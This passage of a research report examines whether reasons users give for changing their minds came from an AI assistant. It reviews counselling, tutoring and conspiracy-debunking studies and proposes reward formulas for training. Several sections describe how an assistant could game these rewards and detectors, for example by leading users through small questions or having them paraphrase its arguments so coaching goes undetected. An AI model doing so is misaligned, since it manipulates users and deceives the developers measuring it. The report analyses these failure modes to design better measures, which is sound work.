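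The comparison with chat has two further limits. First, Atkinson and colleagues looked only at the original post, the winning comment and the explanation, not at any other exchanges between the two people. A chat usually has more turns in which an idea could start. Second, ChangeMyView posters invite disagreement and write for an audience that expects them to say what persuaded them. A user talking privately to an assistant has less reason to mention where an argument came from.

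### Counting clients' own arguments for change

Counsellors faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. Motivational interviewing is for people who are ambivalent about changing something, such as smokers who know the risks but enjoy smoking. The counsellor mostly asks open questions and reflects back what the client says.

Counsellors judge how a session is going by listening for *change talk*, which is anything a client says in favour of changing or about plans to change, such as "I hate getting out of breath on the stairs". The opposite is *sustain talk*, such as "smoking is the only break I get at work". In a successful session, the client voices more change talk than sustain talk.

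A count of change talk has the same weakness as R = u × q, since a client can produce change talk by repeating what the counsellor said. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, which tested a chatbot with 106 smokers, measured the smokers' change talk as a share of their change talk and sustain talk combined. The researchers scored the chatbot's behaviour separately and found that 98% of its utterances followed the method's standards. This is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't supplying people's arguments, but it doesn't show where any particular argument came from.

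Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, came closer to this kind of tracing. They counted clients' change talk and worked out how much of it the counsellor's advice had triggered. People recruited online talked to three counselling systems, all using the language model GPT-4o. One system had sample conversations to imitate, and another followed rules that a program had derived from professional sessions. The third, Zeng and Nakano's own, kept a structured record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans, and used it to decide what to ask about next.

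Each system talked to 24 people about diet and to another 24 about anything they wanted to change. The table compares these chats with sessions led by professional counsellors.

| Counsellor | Change talk per session (diet) | Triggered by advice | Change talk per session (any topic) | Triggered by advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with sample conversations | 1.96 | 78.7% | 3.88 | 82.8% |
| Model with learned rules | 2.42 | 25.9% | 1.96 | 44.7% |
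| Zeng and Nakano's system | 3.96 | 3.2% | 3.88 | 1.1% |
| Professionals | 21.7 | 1.3% | 31.5 | 1.2% |

In the conversations on any topic, the model with sample conversations and Zeng and Nakano's system both produced 3.88 pieces of change talk per session, or about 93 for each system across its 24 people. About 77 of the 93 followed advice from the model with sample conversations, compared with about one for Zeng and Nakano's system. A reward based on the amount of change talk would have scored the two systems equally.

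The professionals' totals are much higher partly because their sessions were spoken, and people say more aloud than they type. Their low advice rates may also reflect closer adherence to the method than is usual in practice, since the sessions on any topic come from a collection that *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* describes as demonstrations.

Participants who talked to the model with sample conversations, rather than the system that left the thinking to them, said they felt the most motivated. They also rated their model highest for practical solutions and for doing what they asked. Many had repeatedly asked for advice, and the model had kept giving it. Zeng and Nakano see this as overreliance on AI. That may be right, but a person who wants to eat better and asks for ideas isn't being manipulated when they get some. A trace should record whether the user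 asked for the argument as well as who stated it first.

"Triggered by advice" is also a rougher measure than a first mention, because a client might respond to advice with a reason of their own. If a counsellor suggests walking to work and the client says that he misses the walks he used to take with his father, the advice prompted the reason but didn't supply it. The measure can also miss a reason that the counsellor did supply. "Wouldn't you sleep better if you ate earlier?" is phrased as a question, so someone counting advice might pass over it, even though it supplies the reason. About 45% of the sentences from Zeng and Nakano's system were questions, compared with 6% for the model with sample conversations. The system's low advice rate is good evidence that it didn't tell people what to do, but weaker evidence that people found their own reasons.

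### Leading questions

A first-mention trace can handle some leading questions. If the assistant asks Dana, "Isn't it easier to buy a good essay than a good test score?", the program can turn the question into a statement and compare it with her reason. The question already contains the claim, so the first mention is the assistant's.

A series of smaller questions is much harder to catch. Suppose the assistant asks Dana what a private essay consultant does, and she says that they more or less write the essay. It asks who can afford one, and she says rich families. It asks whether anyone can sit the test for a rich applicant, and she says no. Finally, it asks whether money helps more with the essay or the test, and she answers that it must be the essay. Dana is the first to state the claim, and no single question contains it. The trace would attribute the claim entirely to her, although the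 assistant chose every step and left her almost nothing to work out.

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, measured something very similar in maths tutoring. The tutor had the correct answer and instructions not to reveal it, and a language model played a student trying to get it. After each exchange, a program searched both sides' messages for the final number, and an LLM judge decided whether the tutor or the student had actually given the answer. If so, the conversation ended.

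Zhao and colleagues used two measures:

- *Tutor leakage* is the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer.
- *Student leakage* is the share in which the student stated the answer, having solved the problem instead of getting the tutor to reveal it.

Because the conversation stopped as soon as the answer, a single number, was stated, the two measures together show how often the tutor or the student stated it first. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the tutor, tutor leakage was 4% and student leakage was 75%. The corresponding rates were 10% and 64% with one smaller tutor, and 14% and 61% with another.

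The tutor may have left nearly all the work to the student, as the 4% suggests, but the 75% could include anything from a student who needed one gentle hint to one who only had to add two numbers the tutor had picked out. Zhao and colleagues say that the student often reached the answer by following the tutor's guidance and hints. They also tested GPT-5, which was much better at withholding answers but sometimes gave hints that were too transparent. They didn't score the quality of hints, so their results can't show how many of the students' answers really came from the tutor.

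Not all of the 75% should count as leading, either. Students sometimes solve problems without help, and the simulated student was more likely to state the answer when the problem was easy. With the smallest tutor, student leakage rose from 47% on the hardest problems to 78% on the easiest. Zhao and colleagues' notation also lists the correct solution as an input to both the student and the tutor. If that isn't a mistake, some students may have repeated an answer they already had.

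To separate these cases, a developer would need to measure how much a question leaves open. One possible test is to have several people or models answer the assistant's question without seeing the rest of the conversation. If almost all of them give Dana's answer, the question probably supplied it, but if their answers vary widely, Dana's is more likely to be her own. For a series of questions, the developer could show them the whole series without Dana's replies.

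This test is only a suggestion, and it would make mistakes, because some open questions have one obvious answer that a well-informed group might all give without being led to it. Macina and colleagues' rule against questions that contain the key step is easier to apply but would miss the series of questions about essay consultants.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a developer wants to find coached rationales and builds a detector that flags reported reasons traced back to the assistant. It will also flag reasons from users who learned something and users who openly credit the assistant. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common coached rationales are, as well as on how good the detector is.

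If 30% of 1,000 reported reasons are coached, the detector flags 80% of those 300 and 40% of the other 700.

| | Coached | Not coached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 280 | 520 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 240 of the 520 flags are right, or 46%. As a formula, the share is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

More than half of the flagged users have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the detector finds four in five of the coached rationales. These figures are invented, but a high rate of false alarms is plausible because candid explanations on ChangeMyView repeat so much of the discussion.

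Finding more of the coached reasons would hardly help. If the detector flagged 95% of them, only 50% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector still flagged 80% of the coached reasons but only 10% of the others, 77% of its flags would be right. So it is probably worth trying to recognize innocent overlap, for example by ignoring the topic's vocabulary and reasons the user listed beforehand. The base rate also matters, since if only 10% of reasons were coached, 18% of the original detector's flags would be right.

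A flag still carries some information. In the original example, a flagged reason has a 46% chance of being coached, and an unflagged one has a 12.5% chance. That isn't enough evidence to accuse a particular user or assistant reply, but a developer could use the total number of flags to compare two assistants. If the share of coached reasons doubled from 30% to 60% and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 64% of reasons instead of 52%.

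That comparison fails if the assistant also changes how it supplies reasons. Suppose training leads it to replace direct arguments with series of small questions, and the detector now flags only 30% of coached reasons. With 60% of reasons coached, it would flag 34% of the total (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4). The number of coached reasons would have doubled while the number of flags fell by about a third, and the developer might think the problem was going away. Using overlap as a penalty would make this more likely, but it could happen even without one.

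### Reported reasons that nobody has traced

To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to ask people why they changed their minds and compare the answers with the conversations. Naveed and Fain (2026) collected almost exactly this material for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They asked 200 Americans to talk with a chatbot about three policy statements, including one in favour of a four-day working week. The chatbot's instructions made it more or less agreeable, depending on the participant's group. After each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the statement again and answered the prompt "Briefly describe why your opinion did or did not change."

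Participants changed their rating in about 37% of the 597 discussions, or roughly 220 times. Each of these discussions has a transcript, and the participant was asked for a reason for the change. Naveed and Fain analysed the ratings but didn't report any analysis of the written reasons or compare them with the transcripts.

Tracing reasons through these transcripts would mean allowing for a filter in the chat. An LLM judge rejected messages that agreed or disagreed without giving a reason, so "I agree" would fail, but "Agreed, it would help with burnout" would pass. This was a sensible way to keep paid participants from typing filler, but it meant that someone who simply agreed had to find a reason to add, and the easiest place to find one was the chatbot's last message. Some of the echoes in the transcripts may therefore be a result of the filter.

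Other researchers won't be able to check, because the consent form promised participants that nobody would share their data with other researchers or use it in future research.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, participants whose belief had fallen said what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments. Most of the 584 answers the researchers coded mentioned facts, evidence and logic tailored to the participant's view, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

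This is encouraging for anyone who hopes people change their minds for good reasons, but the question assumed that the AI's comments had persuaded participants, so they had little opportunity to claim an argument as their own. The codes also record the kind of thing that persuaded people, such as evidence, but not which piece of evidence. A program can't trace "it gave me good evidence" to a particular message. Participants may also have named evidence simply because it is a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

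The smoking chatbot's 106 conversations have been released with each utterance labelled, so the change talk is already marked. The smokers were discussing whether to quit, not explaining a change of opinion, and the chatbot's instructions told it to draw out their reasons. But someone could trace each smoker's arguments to their first mention without recruiting new participants, and find out how often a chatbot that follows such instructions still states the argument before the smoker does.

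## Testing whether the reason supports the user's belief

Even if the chatbot stated every one of the smokers' arguments first, it could be a mistake to dismiss them. A smoker who learned from the chatbot how much he spends on cigarettes each year may now think of that figure whenever he buys a pack.

The main objection to judging reasons by their origin is that people can learn a good argument from an assistant, as they do from a teacher or a book. So finding out who gave a reason first can't settle whether it is Dana's.

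The question is whether the user's belief now rests on the reason, wherever the reason came from. Philosophers call this connection the *basing relation*.

### Having a reason and believing because of it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief is based on a reason when the person holds the belief for that reason. Someone can have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief for a different reason. Dana might know that money buys essays, which is a decent reason to doubt the plan to drop tests, but doubt the plan only because her best friend opposes it.

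A belief can have a cause that isn't a reason for it. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, which gives him a reason, though a poor one. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has them, but she has no reasons for them. An assistant's confident tone could be a user's reason for a belief or only a cause of it. Dana might think "it sounds sure, so it's probably right", or the tone might sway her without her noticing.

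There are two main accounts of the basing relation. On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason that causes or sustains it. Some versions allow the belief to come before the reason, which fits the earlier point that a held reason needn't be the one that changed Dana's mind.

This account has trouble with reasons that cause beliefs in the wrong way. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia led him to believe that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for that belief. An argument could affect Dana in a similar way. A long, technical reply might make her feel out of her depth, and that feeling might make her back down. The argument would have caused her to change her mind without her weighing it.

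On the doxastic (belief-related) account, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on whether the person thinks the reason is a good one for that belief. The encyclopedia's hard case is Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be odd to conclude that his belief about the price of bread now rests on his belief in God.

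Ezekiel is in much the same position as a user with a coached rationale, who accepts both the argument and its relevance because the assistant says so. Keith Korcz, a philosopher who combines the two accounts, counts a person's view that a reason supports a belief only if that view comes from the reason and the belief themselves. This condition excludes Ezekiel, whose view comes from what his leader told him.

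The term "held reason" covers both whether the reason supports the user's belief and whether the user can apply it. Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer shows that someone can understand a reason without their belief depending on it. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. Tarot cards tell the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes them. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he understands it. But the murders are so horrible that only his faith in the cards, not the argument, can overcome his wish to see them all solved.

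Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, finds that unconvincing if the belief comes solely from the cards. Whoever is right, the lawyer could explain his argument to a jury and answer the prosecutor's objections, so a test of whether he understands it would not reveal that his belief depends on the cards.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two further accounts, each of which suggests something a developer could measure. One concerns what people would say to defend a belief if asked, which is roughly what R = u × q scores. The other concerns whether they would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason.

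### Conspiracy theories and lasting changes of mind

Conversations about conspiracy theories provide the best evidence that an AI's arguments can come to support people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

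Participants then had a three-round conversation with the model, which lasted about eight minutes. In the first experiment, the model tried to argue a randomly chosen 60% of them out of the theory by answering the evidence they had given. The rest discussed a neutral topic with it. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who hadn't. Just over a quarter of those who had discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. Ten days and two months later, participants' ratings had not changed significantly from those they gave straight after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. In a second, larger experiment,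 the immediate effect was 12.3 points.

These are the figures as first published. In June 2026, *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original summary, and the new summary still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

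Since the change lasted two months, participants probably weren't agreeing with the chatbot just to be polite or to end the conversation. But most still believed their theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, argues that the psychological longings behind such beliefs remained. If so, participants' beliefs may never have rested only on the evidence they gave.

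### Whether the facts did the work

*Just the Facts* tested which parts of these conversations mattered by removing or changing them one at a time.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
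| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that made a large difference. The model still described the theory as false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. The first experiment could have missed smaller effects, because each of its comparisons could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect.

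The single message is closest to a supplied reason, because the model wrote the whole argument and participants couldn't develop it in conversation. After adjusting for differences in initial belief, it had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. So an argument can change people's beliefs even when they haven't worked it out themselves.

This is good evidence that the arguments caused much of the change, but they could have caused it in the wrong way, as in the Sylvia example. The standard conversation in the first experiment contained about 26 factual claims. A participant could have weighed those claims, or just concluded that anyone who knows so much is probably right.

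In combined data from the second experiment and the two from 2024, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI went with 2.1 more points of belief change. Still, people with low trust moved by 10.7 points more than the control group. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. That counts against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't rule out deference in general, because people defer to human experts too.

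Later work suggests that useful arguments don't have to be facts about the event itself. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, each run soon after the event. Little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the chatbot put more weight on credible sources and on admitting uncertainty, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), but it was still quite effective.

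None of these studies shows that participants held the arguments in this report's sense. In the 2024 follow-ups, participants rated their beliefs but were not asked to explain or use what the model had told them.

### Five tests

A developer could use five tests to check whether a user holds the reason they give. The table applies the tests to Dana after the conversation in which the assistant supplied her argument.

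| Test | What Dana faces | If she holds the reason | If it is a coached rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating it | "Without looking back, why are you less sure?" | She explains that universities would rely more on things money can buy, perhaps with an example of her own | She remembers "something about essays", or repeats the sentence and can't expand on it |
| Applying it to a new case | A music school plans to replace live auditions with recordings sent from home | She sees that rich applicants could pay for a studio and many takes | She sees no connection, because nobody mentioned essays |
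| Answering a rebuttal | "But rich families pay for test tutors too." | She says the question is which of the two money helps with more | She repeats the sentence or drops the point |
| Repeating the question after a delay | The first question again, a month later | She still gives the argument, in some form | She has a different reason, or none |
| Learning that the reason is false | Good evidence that money helps no more with essays than with tests | Her old view recovers | Her new view stays where it was |

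The first four mainly test whether Dana can use the reason. The last tests whether her belief depends on it, and is the only one the superstitious lawyer would fail.

*Restating* is the easiest test to pass without understanding, since a user can simply memorize the sentences. It is also easy to mark unfairly, because people often understand an argument better than they can explain it. The marker should therefore ignore how polished the answer is and check whether the user connects the parts of the argument and adds details of their own, such as Dana's cousin.

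A test that uses *a new case* is harder to pass from memory. But the music school isn't enough, because a user who says that every change favours the rich would get it right by accident. The developer also needs a case where the argument fails, such as the university that picks names by lottery. A user who guesses yes or no has a one in four chance of getting two cases right, and a one in sixteen chance of getting four right. Asking for an explanation would further reduce the chance of passing by luck.

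The new case should also be fairly close to the original. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports an analysis in which arguments against conspiracy theories had larger effects on the beliefs they directly addressed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill at judging claims themselves. A user can hold one argument about admissions without becoming a better judge of arguments in general, so failing a distant test is weak evidence about that argument.

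Some effects extend beyond the theory discussed. In the first experiment from 2024, talking about one conspiracy theory lowered belief in a list of 15 others by about three points on average, according to the original figures. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports suggestive evidence that the conversations made people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events. This may be partly because advice to wait for credible sources also applies to the next shooting. But people could also rate a new theory lower because they feel more doubtful in general, so the rating can't replace asking them what they think of a new case and why.

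*A rebuttal* tests whether the user knows what the argument claims. The words "even more easily" in Dana's sentence already allow for the remark about test tutors, though it sounds like an objection to her point. If she understood the sentence, she can answer the remark.

Giving way to a rebuttal isn't always a failure, though. If someone tells Dana that a university makes applicants write their essays under supervision, she ought to admit that her argument is weaker in that case. Scoring her on whether she stands firm would be a mistake, because a stubborn user who has understood nothing would score well. Some people dislike arguing and will give up a point they understand to avoid a quarrel.

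*A delay* before the test means Dana can't rely on having just read the argument. The developer should ask for the argument rather than its origin, because Zindulka and colleagues found that people misremember the source of their ideas after a week. But people also forget reasons they once held. In the encyclopedia's example, most of us believe that tigers are native to Asia and have no idea how we learned it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief can still rest on the forgotten reason.

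If Dana can't produce or apply the argument after a month, she no longer holds it by the definition used here. But she may have held it on the day of the conversation, so her failure doesn't prove that her original message was a coached rationale. A developer would need to know how often people forget arguments they worked out alone, as Dana did in the first version of her conversation. If people forget arguments supplied by an assistant at the same rate, they are forgetting them in the ordinary way.

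### When the reason turns out to be false

The last test looks the most decisive. Suppose Dana's confidence that universities should drop the test was 80 out of 100 before the conversation and 60 after it. She then learns that money helps no more with essays than with tests. Her confidence should go back to about 80 if her doubt rested only on the argument that money helps more with essays, but stay near 60 if she gave that argument without her doubt depending on it.

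Real people don't always fit this pattern, because of *belief perseverance*, the tendency of beliefs to persist after the evidence that produced them is discredited. In the usual experiment, psychologists tell people that they did well or badly at a task, and later reveal that the scores were made up. Those told they did well still tend to rate their ability higher than those told they did badly. There is little doubt that the scores supported the belief in these experiments, since the researchers created the belief by providing them.

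A common explanation is that people think of further support while they still trust the evidence. Someone told that she scored well on a task may remember other times she did well at something similar, and she still has those memories after learning that the score was fake. Similarly, after a few days of doubting the plan to drop tests, Dana may have thought of her cousin, a news story and a remark by a teacher.

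A small recovery is therefore ambiguous. If Dana's confidence rises only from 60 to 65, the argument may never have mattered to her, it may have led her to other reasons that still support her belief, or she may have had a second good reason all along. The encyclopedia compares a belief with more than one sufficient reason to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table stays up without the middle leg, although that leg could have held it up alone.

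Keeping the belief can be reasonable if the person has found another reason for it. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone thinks Pablo Neruda was a great poet because all great poets are revolutionaries and he was a revolutionary. This person later sees that the inference doesn't work, but learns that Neruda won the Nobel Prize and that its winners are great poets. Asking Dana why she hasn't changed her mind back would help identify such cases, though she may improvise an answer.

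A large recovery can also be misleading. If the assistant tells Dana that its argument was wrong, she may change her mind back because she believes what it tells her, just as she did the first time. Her confidence would return to 80, and the argument would appear to have been her reason for changing her mind.

Users may change their belief partly because they hear the assistant admit a mistake. To measure this effect, a study can have the assistant withdraw a claim the user never relied on. Suppose, with invented figures, that users move back an average of 10 points toward their earlier belief when the assistant withdraws the reason they reported, and 7 points when it withdraws an unrelated remark. Then 7 of the 10 points would come from hearing the assistant admit a mistake, and only 3 from the loss of the reason. Correcting the claim through another source would also help, because the assistant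 would not have to admit a mistake.

This test proves little either way about one person, but it is more useful for comparing groups. A developer could test whether users who got their reason from the assistant recover less than people who worked it out themselves. Belief perseverance should affect both groups, so it is a less plausible explanation for a difference between them than for a small recovery in one person.

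### Asking for reasons before people accept

These tests come after the user gives a reason. A developer could instead try to prevent coached rationales by making people stop and explain themselves before they accept something from an AI. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with students on a data science course at an American university.

Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. The researchers had arranged for four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misused theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and write a brief justification for each decision. One student in the second group didn't finish.

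| | Without justification | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Requiring reasons made students more selective. They accepted an average of about 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions instead of 2.6, and they didn't become more suspicious of the sound ones. The difference in the last row is in the same direction but could be due to chance. About as many students (32.3%) accepted everything in a third group, where the page offered that as a single choice, so separate decisions alone didn't seem to help.

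The students' written justifications were much weaker than their decisions. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often justified it with a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Some students repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's suggestions, especially for a suggestion to restructure the proposal in a way that didn't suit it. They wrote that the change would improve the flow or readability, without considering whether it suited their own text. These students had to give a reason, and they gave the AI's. That is very close to a coached rationale, although Tao and colleagues didn't test what the students understood.

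Some students also gave poor reasons for good decisions. Students most often said they rejected the dubious theory because it contradicted the proposal or was irrelevant to it. Of the 24 who said this, 18 gave no other reason and did not notice that the theory was made up or misrepresented. Only 14 students questioned whether it was true. A student who rejects an invented theory because it contradicts their view might well accept one that supports it.

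The experiment doesn't show exactly why the requirement worked. Writing a justification takes time, and the extra time alone might explain the effect. Being asked for one may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates don't show how people behave with an ordinary assistant.

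A reason-based update reward already depends on users giving a reason, and on this evidence, asking for one may help a little, especially before users make up their minds. Dana might look harder at the assistant's argument if she knew she would have to defend it. But asking won't help people who don't know enough to see what is wrong with the argument. Tao and colleagues worry that the students who benefit most will be those who already know the subject.

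### What the tests cost

Even brief justifications take time. Students who didn't accept everything typically spent about two minutes on the eight decisions without justifications and five minutes with them, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per decision. That may be acceptable in a class, but someone who has just had an eight-minute chat about admissions is unlikely to want five tests afterwards.

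A developer could give each user only one test, chosen at random. That would show how often people pass each test, but not whether Dana in particular holds her reason. It would also avoid the problem of users learning from one test before they take another. A user who can only repeat a reason may come to understand it while working out what it implies for a music school. This is good for the user, but the results would then overstate how much the original conversation helped her understand. For the same reason, anyone who gives the delayed test should compare people who took an earlier test with people who didn't.

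Delayed tests also lose participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 users report an update, 86 return a month later and 60 pass. The pass rate among those who returned is 70%. Among all 100, it could be from 60%, if everyone who stayed away would have failed, to 74%, if they would all have passed. That range is narrow enough to be useful, and Costello and colleagues likewise lost 14% of their paid participants. Ordinary users have less reason to come back. If only 20 return and 14 pass, the rate among those who returned is still 70%, but the rate among all 100 could be from 14% to 94%.

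People can drop out during the conversation too. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of those in the full conversation left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. To check that these departures didn't explain their result, the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. A developer could similarly count missing users as failures, but this would underrate an assistant whose users left only because they were busy.

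The last test also raises an ethical problem. Dana's reason may be true, and if it is, somebody would have to lie to her about a public question she cares about to see what happens when she thinks it is false. Researchers sometimes deceive volunteers who have agreed to take part in a study, and explain the deception afterwards. But the explanation might not fully work, because people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake, which is called belief perseverance. Dana might still believe, falsely, that money doesn't help with essays. An assistant that misleads ordinary users to test them would give them a good reason to stop trusting it.

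The assistant can avoid lying by asking a hypothetical question, such as "Suppose money turned out to help no more with essays than with tests. How sure would you be then?" This takes little effort, and if a user says it would make no difference, the developer has some evidence that the reason doesn't support the belief. However, Dana has to predict her own reaction, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she may only judge how a sensible person ought to react. Someone with a coached rationale could give the right answer because it follows so obviously from the words.

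A test could also use the assistant's real mistakes, so that nobody has to be deceived. An assistant that argues with thousands of people will sometimes tell them something false, and its developer should correct the error anyway. The developer could ask those users how sure they are of their belief before and after the correction. The results would cover only users the developer could still reach and arguments that contained mistakes, which may be weaker than other arguments.

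## Discounting supplied reasons in the reward

Tests like these find coached rationales after a conversation has produced them. A developer could also change the reward so that the assistant gains less by supplying reasons. In the earlier example, asking questions earned an average of 0.15 under R = u × q, and supplying arguments earned 0.45. A better reward would favor asking questions over supplying arguments without making the assistant worse at explaining things.

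| Design | When the assistant earns less | What it might learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap discount | The user's reason resembles something the assistant said | To have users reword its arguments |
| Counterfactual discount | The user probably wouldn't have given the reason without the assistant | To supply reasons that look as if users would have found them anyway |
| Mask and gates | A judge finds that the assistant gave the reason away | To give it away in forms the judge misses |
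| Payment after a later test | The user can't use the reason later | To prepare users for the test |
| Measurement without reward | Never, because reasons don't affect the reward | Nothing about reasons, good or bad |

### Paying less for overlap

The simplest change is to multiply the reward by 1 − s:

R = u × q × (1 − s)

This formula is an illustration, not a published method. Earlier, s was 1 for a supplied reason and 0 for any other. A program can only estimate whether the assistant supplied a reason, so here s is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the user's reason resembles the assistant's messages.

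| What the assistant does | Average reward before the discount | s | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.135 |
| Supplies an argument, which the user repeats | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Supplies an argument, then asks the user to paraphrase it | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.315 |

The discount works as long as users copy the assistant closely. But supplying arguments earns the higher reward again once s falls below 0.7, and the assistant can lower s that far by adding "How would you put that in your own words?" Users may phrase the argument less well than the assistant did, but even if that lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the average is still 0.21.

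Paraphrasing has some value because it is hard to reword an argument without understanding part of it. But it also hides the argument's source from both the program and the person paraphrasing. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own sentence usually claimed it as their own a week later.

Over many conversations, the discount would also give the assistant less reward with candid users than with users who don't say where their reasons came from. Suppose one user writes "you're right that money buys essays more easily than test scores, and I hadn't thought of that", while another rewords the assistant's point and presents it as their own. The first message has the higher s, so the assistant receives less reward for it, although only the second could be a coached rationale.

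A judge that compares meanings would catch the paraphrase. It would still miss a series of small questions that leaves the user to state the conclusion, so training would probably push the assistant toward asking such questions.

### Comparing with what the user would have said anyway

Overlap is only a rough sign of the assistant's influence. A more direct measure is how likely Dana was to give her reason with the assistant's messages, and how likely she was to give it without them. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the assistant has made the reason twelve times as likely. A developer could multiply the reward by the inverse of that figure, up to a maximum of 1:

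R = u × q × min(1, p₀/p₁)

p₀ is the probability without the assistant's messages, and p₁ is the probability with them. This formula is also only an illustration. If p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.60, a reason with a q of 0.9 would earn 0.9 × 0.05/0.60 = 0.075. If p₀ were 0.50 instead, the reason would earn 0.75, which seems fair when the assistant only mentioned a reason Dana might well have given anyway.

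Good questions also raise the probability. Suppose the two questions in Dana's first conversation raised it from 0.05 to 0.25. The reward for her reason would then fall to a fifth of its original value, although she found the reason herself. The average reward for asking questions would fall from 0.15 to 0.03, so the assistant would gain little by asking them.

"Without the assistant's messages" is ambiguous. The developer could compare Dana with someone who talked to nobody, or with someone who had an ordinary conversation with open questions. With the second baseline, p₀ is 0.25, so asking keeps its full reward of 0.15. Supplying the argument keeps 0.25/0.60 of its reward, which leaves about 0.19 on average. That is still more than asking earns, so the developer would need a steeper discount. Squaring the ratio, for example, would reduce the average reward for supplying the argument to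 about 0.08.

Researchers have faced the same choice with recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) penalizes systems that change what their users like, using two baselines: the user's initial preferences and an estimate of how those preferences would have shifted naturally. For Dana, these would correspond to the reasons she could give before the chat and the reasons she would reach through ordinary questions.

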